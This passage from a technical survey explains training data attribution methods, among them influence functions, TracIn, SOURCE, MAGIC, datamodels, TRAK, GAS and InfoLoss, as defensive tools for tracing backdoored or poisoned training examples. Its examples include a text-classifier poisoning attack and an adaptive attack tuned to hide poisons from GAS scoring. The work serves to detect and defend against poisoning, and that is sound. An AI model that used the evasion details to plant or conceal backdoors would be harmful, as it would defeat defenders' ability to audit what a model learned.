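The coefficient αᵢ is −1/(2λn) times the slope of the loss on example i with respect to its score for that class. A training example therefore matters if its representation resembles the query's and if changing its score would still reduce its loss. Positive terms raise the class score and negative ones lower it. In one of Yeh and colleagues' cases, a model misclassified an antelope as a deer. Many of the training images that had lowered the antelope score showed antelopes with other animals and were labeled as the other animal.

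The decomposition is exact only where the gradient is zero, and ordinary training rarely reaches such a point. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit the last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the original network's outputs. For a standard image network on CIFAR-10 this took under a minute, and the recomputed outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the real ones. But the method then explains a slightly different model, as Garima and colleagues point out, and it leaves out any effect the training examples had on the earlier layers. Much of a backdoor trigger's effect may arise in those layers, since they determine whether the network's representation picks up a small yellow square.

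### Following a change through the rest of the run

TracIn measures how an example changed the loss on the query at the step where it was used, but later steps also alter that effect. For example, if a model has one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the small shift an example caused in the parameter by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so only about a tenth of the shift is left after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.99 and about 90% is left. Changes in sharply curved directions therefore fade much faster than changes in flat ones.

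Unrolling takes this into account by treating the whole training run as one calculation and differentiating the final parameters with respect to the weight on an example. Each use of the example contributes its own shift, multiplied by the factors of all the later steps. Like influence functions, unrolling estimates the effect of removing the example, but it doesn't require training to have converged. However, it needs the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model on which anyone had done exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters.

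Their own method, SOURCE, makes the calculation affordable by dividing training into a few segments. Within each segment it treats the average gradient, the average curvature and the learning rate as constant, and it treats the random variation at different steps as independent. The many multiplications then collapse into one formula. Where an influence function divides a gradient by the curvature σ, SOURCE multiplies it by

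(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

where K is the number of steps in the segment. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps and a curvature of 5, this gives 0.2, the same as dividing by 5. With a curvature of 0.001 it gives about 10, while plain division would give 1,000, because a hundred short steps can't carry the parameters that far. Damping has nearly the same effect if λ is set to 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here. Influence functions with damping are thus roughly a version of SOURCE with a single segment, and the formula supplies a value for λ that researchers otherwise have to tune by hand.

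In their experiments, Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints and three segments, using EK-FAC for the curvature. This takes six times as much compute as influence functions with EK-FAC, but averaging the parameters within each segment reduces that to three times. They tested models with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters on regression, image, text-classification and language tasks. They compared methods by the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and retrained effects over random training subsets. When each method used a single trained model, SOURCE scored highest on all the tasks. When the methods could combine ten models, it still led on all but CIFAR-10. No method did well at predicting the effect of removing a single example, because retraining is so noisy.

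SOURCE had its clearest lead in settings where influence functions are weakest. On networks trained for only three passes over data with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted, SOURCE did better than TracIn, which did better than influence functions. SOURCE can also handle training in stages by treating each stage as its own segment. If an attacker poisoned the first stage and the developer then fine-tuned the model on clean data, SOURCE can estimate how much of the first stage's effect survived. Influence functions have to pool the two datasets and assume that the final model fits both.

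### Near-exact attribution with MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by computing the derivative exactly. The method works backwards through the training run from the finished model. At each step, it tracks how sensitive the query is to the parameters at that point and computes how much the weight on each example in the batch mattered. It saves only a few training states and recomputes the others as needed, so memory is no longer the obstacle.

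MAGIC also makes a narrower prediction than most methods, which estimate how models trained without an example would behave on average over different random starting points and batch orders. Ilyas and Engstrom fix both, so that the same data always produce the same model, and predict how that particular model would have turned out without the example. This removes the random variation that no attribution method can predict.

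MAGIC predicts the effects of removing training examples very accurately. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instruction data by training small add-on matrices, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also got the size of the changes right, whereas the two other methods, one of them influence functions with EK-FAC, were wrong by orders of magnitude. Part of the gap probably comes from the test, which used a single training run, while the other methods are designed to predict an average over many runs.

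Accuracy fell as the removed share rose towards 20%, because the estimate is still a straight-line extrapolation from the full training set. The 500 patched images in a typical CIFAR-10 attack are also 1% of the data, but the model learns the same rule from all of them, so removing them together probably changes it far more than removing 500 random images. The published tests cover only random removals, so a score of 0.96 may not carry over to poisoned images.

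For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, and the rival methods took 20 to 100 times as long. Their compute hardly grows with more queries, however, while a hundred queries with MAGIC take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs. MAGIC could therefore be practical for a defender who has one suspicious prediction from a small model.

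The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a tiny extra weight on an example roughly doubles its effect on the result. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and adapting one can take work. A simpler fix is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out any effect that poisoned examples had during those steps.

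### What a defender has to have kept

Influence functions use the data and the final parameters. TracInCP also needs checkpoints saved while the model was still learning, with their learning rates. SOURCE needs the same records plus the number of steps between checkpoints, but not the order of the examples, because it averages over possible orders. MAGIC needs a run that the defender can replay exactly, which requires the starting parameters, the contents of every batch and all the optimizer's settings.

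Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) say in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that often only the final model is available. They propose training that model further to measure how sensitive it is to each example, using adjustments and averaging to separate the example's effect from that of the extra training. A defender can instead retrain from the start to replace the missing checkpoints. The new model will differ from the one that failed, but with the poison still in the data it will most likely learn the same backdoor, and the defender can then trace the error in the new model.

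## How do datamodels and TRAK learn influence from retrained models?

A defender with enough compute to retrain a model many times can learn from the results which examples matter, without following gradients through a training run. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of models on random parts of a training set. They fitted a simple function that predicts a model's response to one query based on which examples were in its training subset. This function is the datamodel, and its weights are the attribution scores.

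### From random subsets to scores

The procedure starts by drawing a random subset of the training set, typically half of it, and training a model on that subset from scratch. The program then runs the query through the model and records the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. It repeats this with a fresh subset thousands of times. Each repetition gives one margin and a list of ones and zeros that marks which examples were in the subset. The last step fits a linear function to these pairs:

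predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over every training example i in the subset

The weight θᵢ is the attribution score of example i, and θ₀ is a constant. The fit chooses the weights that minimise

average over all models of (predicted margin − recorded margin)² + λ × sum of |θᵢ|

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, because the method assumes that a query depends on only a few training examples. Without this penalty, the function fits noise. A datamodel fitted to 300,000 models with no penalty predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

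The margin can change while the predicted label stays the same, so fitting to it uses more information than fitting to whether each prediction was correct. To trace an error, an investigator can compute the margin for the attacker's class instead of the correct one. Training examples with positive weights are then the ones that support the error.

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds on one fast GPU, so a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 a day and finish in about a week. They trained another 1.5 million models on random tenths, and about 4 million in total across two image datasets and several subset sizes. They could use the same models for every query, which let them fit a datamodel for each of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. But few models train in 17 seconds. If a model took a day to train, 300,000 runs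 would occupy one machine for more than 800 years.

### How well a linear function predicts

Ilyas and colleagues tested their datamodels on random halves of the training set that they had not used in the fit, averaging 100 models per subset to remove the randomness of training. Predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99, although there was no obvious reason to expect a linear function to work, since training a deep network is a long and very nonlinear calculation. That figure pools many queries, so part of it reflects the large differences between easy and hard images, but they report a strong linear relationship for single images too.

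A harder test is to remove chosen examples from the full training set, because the fit used no such subsets. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, chosen by several rules, and retrained. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images.

They also used datamodels to find the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the model misclassify a test image. The search removes the 10 images with the highest weights, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, retrains the model each time, and estimates where the margin crosses zero. Removing 250 or fewer training images was enough for about half of 300 test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. The best rival method had to remove more than 600 images to succeed on a fifth of the test images. An investigator could run the same search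 on an error to see how many training examples must be removed to correct it.

The size of the random subsets affects which training examples get weight. In an example from Ilyas and colleagues, the query is an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset contains plenty of similar photographs, every model gets the query right, the margin hardly varies, and no single photograph gets much weight. With smaller subsets, some models see few or no similar photographs, and the fit can divide the effect among those photographs. Large subsets work better for a query that depends on only a handful of images. The 500 stickered stop signs would be difficult at either size. A random half contains about 250 of them and a random tenth about 50, so the backdoor may well appear in every model.

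### Four poisoned examples

A small case shows what the weights mean for removing an error. Suppose four poisoned examples support a wrong answer. The margin is the score for the attacker's class minus the highest other score, so the model makes the error when the margin is positive. Clean data alone give a margin of −1.0, and each poisoned example adds 0.6.

| Poisoned examples left | Margin for the attacker's class | Does the model make the error? |
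|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1 | −0.4 | No |
| 0 | −1.0 | No |

An investigator who finds and deletes two of the four poisoned examples, then retrains, gets the same wrong answer. Deleting three removes the error. Partial removal can therefore fail to fix the error even when every deleted example was poisoned. Someone who looks only at the predicted label could conclude that the two deleted examples were harmless, but deleting them lowered the margin from 1.4 to 0.2.

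A datamodel easily recovers the 0.6 here. Each poisoned example appears in about half of the random halves of the training set. Models trained with a given poisoned example have an average margin of 0.5, while those trained without it average −0.1, and the difference is the example's weight.

Poisoned examples may also be redundant. Suppose any one of the four is enough to raise the margin to 1.4, and only removing all of them brings it back to −1.0. Models trained on a given poisoned example then always have a margin of 1.4, while models trained without it average 1.1, because one in eight of them contains none of the other three. Each poisoned example's weight drops to 0.3. Ignoring the penalty, the fitted function predicts a margin of 0.65 with all four removed, which wrongly implies that the error would remain.

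Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, would give each poisoned example 0.6 in both cases. An example's Shapley value is the change it causes when it joins the training set, averaged over every order in which the examples could join. *Data Shapley* (2019) applies the rule to training data and proves that no other rule meets its three fairness conditions, which leave-one-out influence fails. Defenders seldom use it to find poison, most likely because of the training it requires and what it usually measures. An exact calculation needs a model for every possible subset, which is 16 models for four examples and a number with about 15,000 digits for 50,000. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) develops approximations, but these still require a lot of training. The payoff is also usually overall performance,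 such as test accuracy, which the yellow-square backdoor lowered by less than one percentage point. Using the margin on a failed query as the payoff would fix this, but the calculation would still require a lot of training.

### The linear datamodelling score

The field's usual test of accuracy also comes from the idea behind datamodels. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the linear datamodelling score (LDS) in *TRAK*, and it applies to any method that gives each training example a score. For each query, they draw 100 random halves of the training set, train five models on each half, and average the five models' outputs. They then predict an output for each half by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs, and the final figure is the mean over 2,000 queries.

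For example, suppose four subsets contain one, two, three and four of the poisoned examples above, and each example has a score of 0.6. The sums are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. If the retrained margins are −0.4, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.9, the last two are in the wrong order and the rank correlation is 0.8. The LDS depends only on the order, so a method whose scores are all ten times too large can still reach 1.

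Researchers adopted the linear datamodeling score (LDS) because the alternatives were worse. Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and an image that looks like the query need not have influenced it. Success at one task, such as finding wrong labels, may not carry over to others. Comparing attribution scores with leave-one-out retraining takes thousands of runs, which is a reason *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives for using the LDS. Park and colleagues say an LDS needs 100 to 500 models, and the same models can test every method on every query.

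That is still too many for large models. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes the LDS as too computationally demanding for tuning a method's settings in practice. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, offers substitutes for the LDS when a model can't be retrained hundreds of times. One of them tests whether a method retrieves the texts that imply a synthetic fact.

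Random variation between training runs also pulls the LDS towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use the standard formula for this effect. With R models per subset, the measured correlation is the noise-free one divided by

√(1 + ν/R)

where ν is the variance between models trained on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. They measured a ν of 3.43 on CIFAR-10, so with five models per subset the score comes out about 23% too low. On two language tasks ν was 0.19 and 0.39, and the loss is under 4%. Scores from different data sets are therefore not directly comparable. Vary and colleagues estimate ν from as few as two models per subset and correct for it, which matched the accuracy of the usual five-model procedure with two to five times fewer training runs.

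The LDS also evaluates a method only by the sums of its scores. Every poisoned example had a Shapley value of 0.6 both when the effects of the four added up and when any one was enough to produce the full effect, although the two cases call for different deletions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that different relationships between training subsets and outputs can produce identical scores, and that a test of the scores alone can't distinguish those relationships.

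### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) to match the accuracy of datamodels with only a handful of trained models. It replaces the network with a much simpler model in which the influence of each training example is easy to calculate.

TRAK first treats the network's output as linear in its parameters near their final trained values. The output it uses is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the label in question. A small change in the parameters changes this output by about the dot product of that change and the output's gradient. Training the network then amounts to logistic regression, with each example's gradient as its features.

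Each of these lists has one number per network parameter, so TRAK shortens them by random projection. Each new number is the sum of the gradient's entries, each multiplied by a random weight. This preserves dot products on average. For example, the gradients (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. With the random signs (+, +) they become 3 and 4, and the product is 12. With (+, −) they become −1 and 2, and the product is −2. The average of 12 and −2 is 5, the original dot product. A result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that a few thousand random sums usually come close for long lists too. Park and colleagues kept between 4,000 and 20,000 numbers per gradient in most experiments. Keeping more helped only up to a point, after which the LDS fell, perhaps because a rougher projection also smooths out noise.

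TRAK then computes the score from the shortened gradients:

score of example i = φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ is the shortened gradient of the query, φᵢ is the shortened gradient of training example i, Φ is the table of all the training examples' shortened gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's label. The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian used in influence functions. With 4,000 numbers per gradient, it has only 16 million entries and can be inverted exactly. The last factor gives an example with pᵢ = 0.99 a fiftieth of the weight of one with pᵢ = 0.5. Park and colleagues left out the leverage correction because it made little difference in their tests.

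Finally, TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a different random half of the data. This reduces the effect of random differences between training runs and, as with datamodels, helps when several examples have similar effects on the model. On tasks with many classes, TRAK also sets small scores to zero.

### How the methods compared

Park and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and QNLI, a language task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

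| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LDS 0.271 with 20 models | LDS 0.199 with 5,000 models | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| QNLI | LDS 0.416 with 10 models | LDS 0.344 with 20,000 models | 0.077 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet | LDS 0.188 with 100 models | LDS 0.145 with 30,000 models | 0.008 | 0.037 |

On CIFAR-10, this took 20 minutes of computing for TRAK and about 42 hours for datamodels. Datamodels can outperform TRAK if they use many more trained models. The comparison used a weak version of influence functions, computed with LiSSA on only the network's last layer because the calculation failed with more layers.

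TRAK also did well when Park and colleagues removed the examples it ranked highest. They fine-tuned a small language model on short texts and looked for the texts that had taught it particular facts. A keyword search was better than TRAK at finding texts that state a fact. But retraining without the texts TRAK picked lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for those the keyword search picked and 12% for those the benchmark lists as stating the facts. The texts that cause an answer can therefore differ from those that contain it, and someone reading through the data would probably pick the wrong ones.

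Newer methods, including SOURCE and MAGIC, have since passed TRAK's scores. MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 in a test that removed only 1% of the data, whereas Park and colleagues removed half. However, Ilyas and Engstrom point out that predicting one particular model, as MAGIC does, is harder in principle. Perfect predictions for individual models could be averaged to give their typical behaviour, but a perfect prediction of typical behaviour doesn't show what one model will do. This matters to a defender whose deployed model has failed, because datamodels and TRAK describe what the training procedure tends to produce rather than that particular model.

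Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) later explained, in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, why TRAK can be useful despite its low scores. They traced most of its error to the linear approximation and the random projection, and found that its exact ranking of the examples can differ a lot from the true one, but that examples with a large influence stay well apart from those with a small one. The projection narrows this gap, and by their estimates shortening the gradients a hundredfold shrinks it about tenfold. Their main proofs assume more training examples than parameters, which rules out most modern networks. They also define influence as the effect of removing a single example, so TRAK could rank a large group of near-identical poisoned examples low without making any error under this definition.

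## Why do these scores often overlook poisoned examples?

In the two-checkpoint example, TracInCP ranked a clean example above a poisoned one, although the poisoned example's gradient pointed in exactly the same direction as the query's at the second checkpoint. By then the poisoned example's gradient had shrunk to a twentieth of its earlier length, which lowered its score. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that this usually happens to poisoned examples in real networks. A network tends to learn the attacker's rule quickly and then predicts the attacker's label with near certainty. The loss on the poisoned examples becomes tiny, and so do their gradients, so any score computed from those gradients is low. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

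### From a small loss to a small score

The penalty follows from the chain rule of calculus, which splits an example's gradient into two parts:

gradient of the loss = (slope of the loss as the network's output changes) × (gradient of the output)

The output gradient describes how the parameters affect the network's answer on a training example, while the loss slope depends only on how far that answer is from the label. For a two-class classifier with one output, the size of the loss slope is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. At p = 0.9, the loss and the slope are both about 0.1. At p = 0.9999, both are about 0.0001. If two training examples have the same output gradient but these different values of p, the one with p = 0.9999 gets about a thousandth of the other's score.

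All the gradient-based methods include the loss slope. Influence functions and TracIn include it by using the whole gradient, representer points use it as part of the coefficient αᵢ, and TRAK includes it as the factor 1 − pᵢ. Influence functions also multiply by the inverse Hessian, but this doesn't cancel the slope because the matrix is the same for every training example.

For models with a single output, Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the loss curve is always flatter where the loss is lower. The loss must be smooth, strictly convex, and either always falling as the output rises or symmetric around zero. If it always falls, a lower loss means a higher output. The slope is negative and, by convexity, moves towards zero as the output rises, so the curve is flatter at the example with the lower loss. A symmetric loss is flat at zero and gets steeper in both directions as the loss rises. These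 conditions cover the usual two-class loss and squared error.

With more classes, the rule usually holds but has exceptions. If a ten-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and one wrong label the other 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the length of the slope is 0.71. If it gives the correct label 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong labels, the loss is higher, at 0.80, but the slope is shorter, at 0.58. The theorem also leaves out the output gradient, which can be long even when the loss is small. Whether low-loss examples have short gradients in a deep network therefore has to be measured.

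### Frogs, aeroplanes and zeros

Hammoudeh and Lowd measured it with their test of frogs, aeroplanes and 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. They wanted no doubt about which examples were responsible for the network's answers. They chose frogs and aeroplanes from the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes because a network trained only on those 10,000 photographs came closest to splitting new zeros evenly between the two classes, at 47.5% to 52.5%. When they added the 150 zeros to the training set, the network classified every new zero as an aeroplane.

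Hammoudeh and Lowd then trained 30 small, fast ResNet9 networks on data that included the zeros. For each network, they picked one new zero as the query and scored the whole training set with influence functions, representer points, TracIn and TracInCP. None of the four methods consistently placed training zeros among its top five, even though they had designed the task to be unrealistically easy. Influence functions gave their highest scores to frogs, which belong to the other class.

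The loss on the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, and the zeros' gradients were typically correspondingly shorter. Influence functions and representer points did up to ten times worse than TracIn and TracInCP. They use only the final model, in which the loss on the zeros is already tiny. The other two also use checkpoints from early in training, when the loss on the zeros was still higher than on the photographs.

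### How quickly a model learns a trigger

How soon the loss falls depends on both the attack and the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, study this by adding the poison gradually. They train a classifier to minimise

loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned examples + λ × penalty on large weights

and raise β from 0, where the poison has no effect, to 1, where it counts in full. The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on new inputs that carry the trigger at each value of β. A curve that drops steeply belongs to a model that picks up the trigger easily. To compare models, Cinà and colleagues take the slope at β = 0 and rescale it as −(2/π) × arctan(slope). A slope of −1 becomes 0.5, a slope of −10 becomes about 0.94, and a value near 0 means that the model barely begins to learn the trigger.

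In these experiments, models learned a trigger faster when the attacker added more poisoned examples, when the trigger was larger and more visible, and when the model was more complex. In a two-dimensional example, a classifier with a strong penalty on large weights learned the trigger only when β reached 1, while one with a weak penalty learned it at a low β. With some settings, the classifier stayed accurate on clean data and the backdoor failed. The experiments mostly use simple classifiers trained on 1,500 images from two classes, along with two standard image networks fine-tuned on a ten-class photograph collection, so the exact settings may not carry over to large networks trained from scratch.

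Cinà and colleagues compute the slope with influence functions, summing the influence of every poisoned example on every triggered test input. This works because they evaluate the formula on the clean model, which still gets the poisoned examples wrong and therefore has large gradients on them. A defender only has the poisoned model, which fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly. The conditions that make a backdoor effective probably also lower the scores of the examples behind it, although Cinà and colleagues did not test this.

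### Dividing by the length of the gradient

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. They call this renormalisation. Applied to TracInCP, it gives a method called gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS score of z = sum, over the saved checkpoints, of η × (q · g) / (length of q × length of g)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Take the first checkpoint in the earlier example, where the learning rate is 0.1, the query's gradient is (1, 1) and the poisoned example's is (2, 0). Their dot product is 2 and their lengths are 1.41 and 2, so the cosine is 0.71 and the contribution is 0.071. The other entries follow in the same way:

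| Checkpoint | Poisoned, TracInCP | Poisoned, GAS | Clean, TracInCP | Clean, GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.30 | 0.071 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.171 | 0.40 | 0.102 |

The poisoned example now ranks first. At the first checkpoint, both gradients are at the same angle to the query's, so the division removes the clean example's lead and leaves the two tied. At the second checkpoint, the poisoned example scores higher because its short gradient no longer lowers its score.

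Dividing by the length of the query's gradient also matters when a method uses several checkpoints. That gradient is usually longest early in training, or whenever the model at that checkpoint still gives a different answer from the final model, and without the division those checkpoints would dominate the total. Influence functions use only one model, so the length of the query's gradient is the same for every training example and doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing by the length of the training example's gradient is enough. For representer points, renormalisation replaces the loss slope with its sign.

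A second version, GAS-L, divides each layer's part of the gradient by its own length. Hammoudeh and Lowd introduced it because a few layers can account for most of a gradient's length. In a ResNet9 with a backdoor, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the attacked input's gradient. Plain GAS may miss traces of the poison that lie in the middle layers.

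On the frog and aeroplane test, renormalisation raised every method's AUPRC, by a factor of up to 25. All the renormalised methods consistently placed zeros in their top five, and GAS did best by a wide margin.

### Four published attacks

Handwritten zeros are an easy poison to spot, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested four attacks published by other researchers. The speech attack adds a short burst of white noise to the start of a recorded digit, which makes the model classify it as the next digit up. The image backdoor alters 150 of 10,000 training images by changing one pixel, changing four pixels, or blending faint noise over the whole image. The other two are the text attack on the sentiment classifier and the convex-polytope attack, each with 50 poisoned examples. Each method's query was one attacked prediction. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples, averaged over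 the settings that Hammoudeh and Lowd report for each attack.

| Attack | GAS | GAS-L | TracInCP | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Image backdoor | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Text poison | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Image poison, correct labels | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The gap is widest for text, where the model had 125 million parameters and the poison was 0.07% of the data. Influence functions did only about six times better than chance on text but reasonably well on speech, so the low-loss penalty doesn't always ruin the scores.

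Most of the improvement comes from the division itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd ran GAS with only the final checkpoint on the text attack and got 0.89 to 0.99, depending on the review. For the image poison, the final checkpoint alone gave 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 for several checkpoints. Different poisoned images may matter most at different points in training, so a single checkpoint could miss some of them.

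When the number of convex-polytope poisons rose from 50 to 400, the AUPRC of TracInCP, the unnormalised score, fell from 0.50 to 0.24, even though the AUPRC expected from random ranking rose eightfold. GAS fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. The low-loss explanation predicts a drop like TracInCP's, because each extra poisoned image helps the model fit the others.

### Reasons for caution

A training example with a long gradient moves the parameters further, so gradient length is informative. Hammoudeh and Lowd stress this, but they object that the usual scores depend almost entirely on length. These scores favour examples that affect many predictions a little, such as outliers and mislabelled examples, over examples that affect a few predictions a lot. GAS ignores gradient length, so it gives the same weight to an example that barely changed the model as to one that changed it substantially, if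 their gradients point the same way.

GAS scores therefore no longer estimate a quantity that retraining could check. A TracInCP score approximates how much an example lowered the query's loss, but the 0.171 in the table above has no such meaning. An investigator can use GAS scores only to decide which examples to inspect first, not to work out how many to delete before the error disappears.

Normalised scores also work on unpoisoned data. Hammoudeh and Lowd took CIFAR-10 images that a fine-tuned network sometimes misclassified, removed the training images each method ranked highest, and retrained 20 times. Across five pairs of classes, removing images by the renormalised rankings raised the error on the chosen image at least as much, on average, as removing them by the original rankings. The advantage over ordinary influence functions narrowed as they removed more data.

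It is also unclear what to divide by. Dividing by the loss slope alone should be enough if the slope is the whole problem. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried this with TracInCP. The modified method reached an AUPRC of 0.998 on the frog and aeroplane test, better than GAS, and did about as well as GAS on the backdoors. GAS was better on the text attack, probably because the output gradients of such a large model also vary widely in length.

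An attacker who knows about GAS can try to hide the poisons from it. Hammoudeh and Lowd changed the convex-polytope attack so that it also lowered the poisons' estimated GAS scores. GAS's AUPRC fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the attack succeeded about as often as before, 63% of the time compared with 64%. Giving more weight to lowering the scores cut the success rate to 5%. But the extra calculation needed at least twelve times as much memory, and their graphics cards had only 11.5 gigabytes, so they had to use fewer poisons and only four stand-in checkpoints. An attacker with modern hardware could use more of both.

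These results are all from 2022, and the largest model had 125 million parameters. GAS takes about as long as TracInCP. On an older GPU, a single query against the text model took almost eight hours, or about two and a half hours per query when the program handled five together.

### A second look in 2026

Later work found the same weakness with newer influence methods. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, propose a score called InfoLoss, which measures how much less certain the answer to the query would be if some training examples were missing. A trained network gives a fixed output with no uncertainty attached, so they replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a variance. Like TRAK, this replacement treats the network as linear around its trained parameters. They also turn classification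 into regression, where the variance depends on the inputs and not on the labels. For a single example z, the variance at the query after removing z is

variance with all the data + c² / (σ² − v)

where v is the remaining variance at z, c is the covariance between z and the query, and σ² is the amount of noise the model assumes in the training labels. Suppose σ² is 1, v is 0.5, c is 0.2 and the query's variance is 0.1. Removing z raises the variance to 0.18, and InfoLoss is half the natural logarithm of 0.18/0.1, about 0.29. The training loss appears nowhere in the calculation. To choose a set, the program picks the example with the largest effect, removes it and recalculates. Near-copies therefore gain importance as their twins disappear, which should help with examples like the stickered stop signs.

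Tailor and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. Each of the ten classes had its own trigger, a random three-by-three grid of black and white pixels in the bottom-right corner, on 50 images relabelled as the next class. The backdoor worked almost every time. For each triggered query, the researchers counted how many of the 50 responsible images a method placed in its top 50, and averaged over 100 queries:

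| Method | Share of the 50 found | Does the loss slope enter the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.011 | No |
| TracIn, final checkpoint only | 0.010 | Yes |
| TRAK | 0.009 | Yes |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.058 | Yes |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.985 | No |
| InfoLoss | 1.000 | No |

The random result of about 1% is consistent with searching only the 5,000 or so images with a single label, as Tailor and colleagues did in their other CIFAR-10 experiment with the same type of network. That experiment removed the top-ranked images for ordinary queries and retrained the network, and TRAK came close to InfoLoss. So TRAK's near-random result on the backdoor doesn't mean that it fails on this network in general. Influence functions with EK-FAC usually ranked at least one of the right images near the top, but found only about three of the 50.

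The pattern in the table fits the low-loss explanation, but Tailor and colleagues did not test it directly. Comparing representations, which needs no gradients, did nearly as well as InfoLoss. This may be partly because of the attack, in which the 50 images in each group share the same distinctive mark. InfoLoss scores also have no sign, so they can't separate examples that support an answer from those that oppose it, and the method's noise setting needs tuning on held-out data.

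They did not include GAS in their comparison, although for single examples InfoLoss is close to RelatIF, an earlier method that also normalises influence scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd's results suggest that normalising would have helped even with only the final checkpoint. On one pair of classes from their own image backdoor, GAS scored between 0.86 and 0.999 using that checkpoint alone.

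## How accurate are the scores on deep networks?

A score can rank poisoned examples low and still estimate their influence correctly. Researchers have argued about whether the estimates are correct on deep networks since *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence functions with retraining on networks of increasing size. Before that, one of the few successful tests on a neural network was Koh and Liang's, on a network with only 2,600 parameters.

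### The case that the scores are fragile

Basu and colleagues began with the Iris data, which describes 150 flowers of three species by four measurements each. The networks were small enough for the researchers to invert the exact Hessian, so an inaccurate inverse could not explain a bad result. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, removed one training flower and continued training from the same parameters for another 7,500 steps. They then took the test flower with the highest loss and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in its loss, using the most influential sixth of the training flowers.

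For a network with one small hidden layer, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, with a considerable drop at eight layers. The maximum curvature of the loss rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues attribute part of the error to this, because a straight-line estimate becomes inaccurate sooner where the loss curves sharply. In one of their tests, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

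They then tested image networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where they had to approximate the inverse Hessian. For each query, they took the 40 training images with the largest scores and retrained the network without each one in turn. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest.

| Network | Digits, highest-loss query | Digits, median-loss query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, median-loss query |
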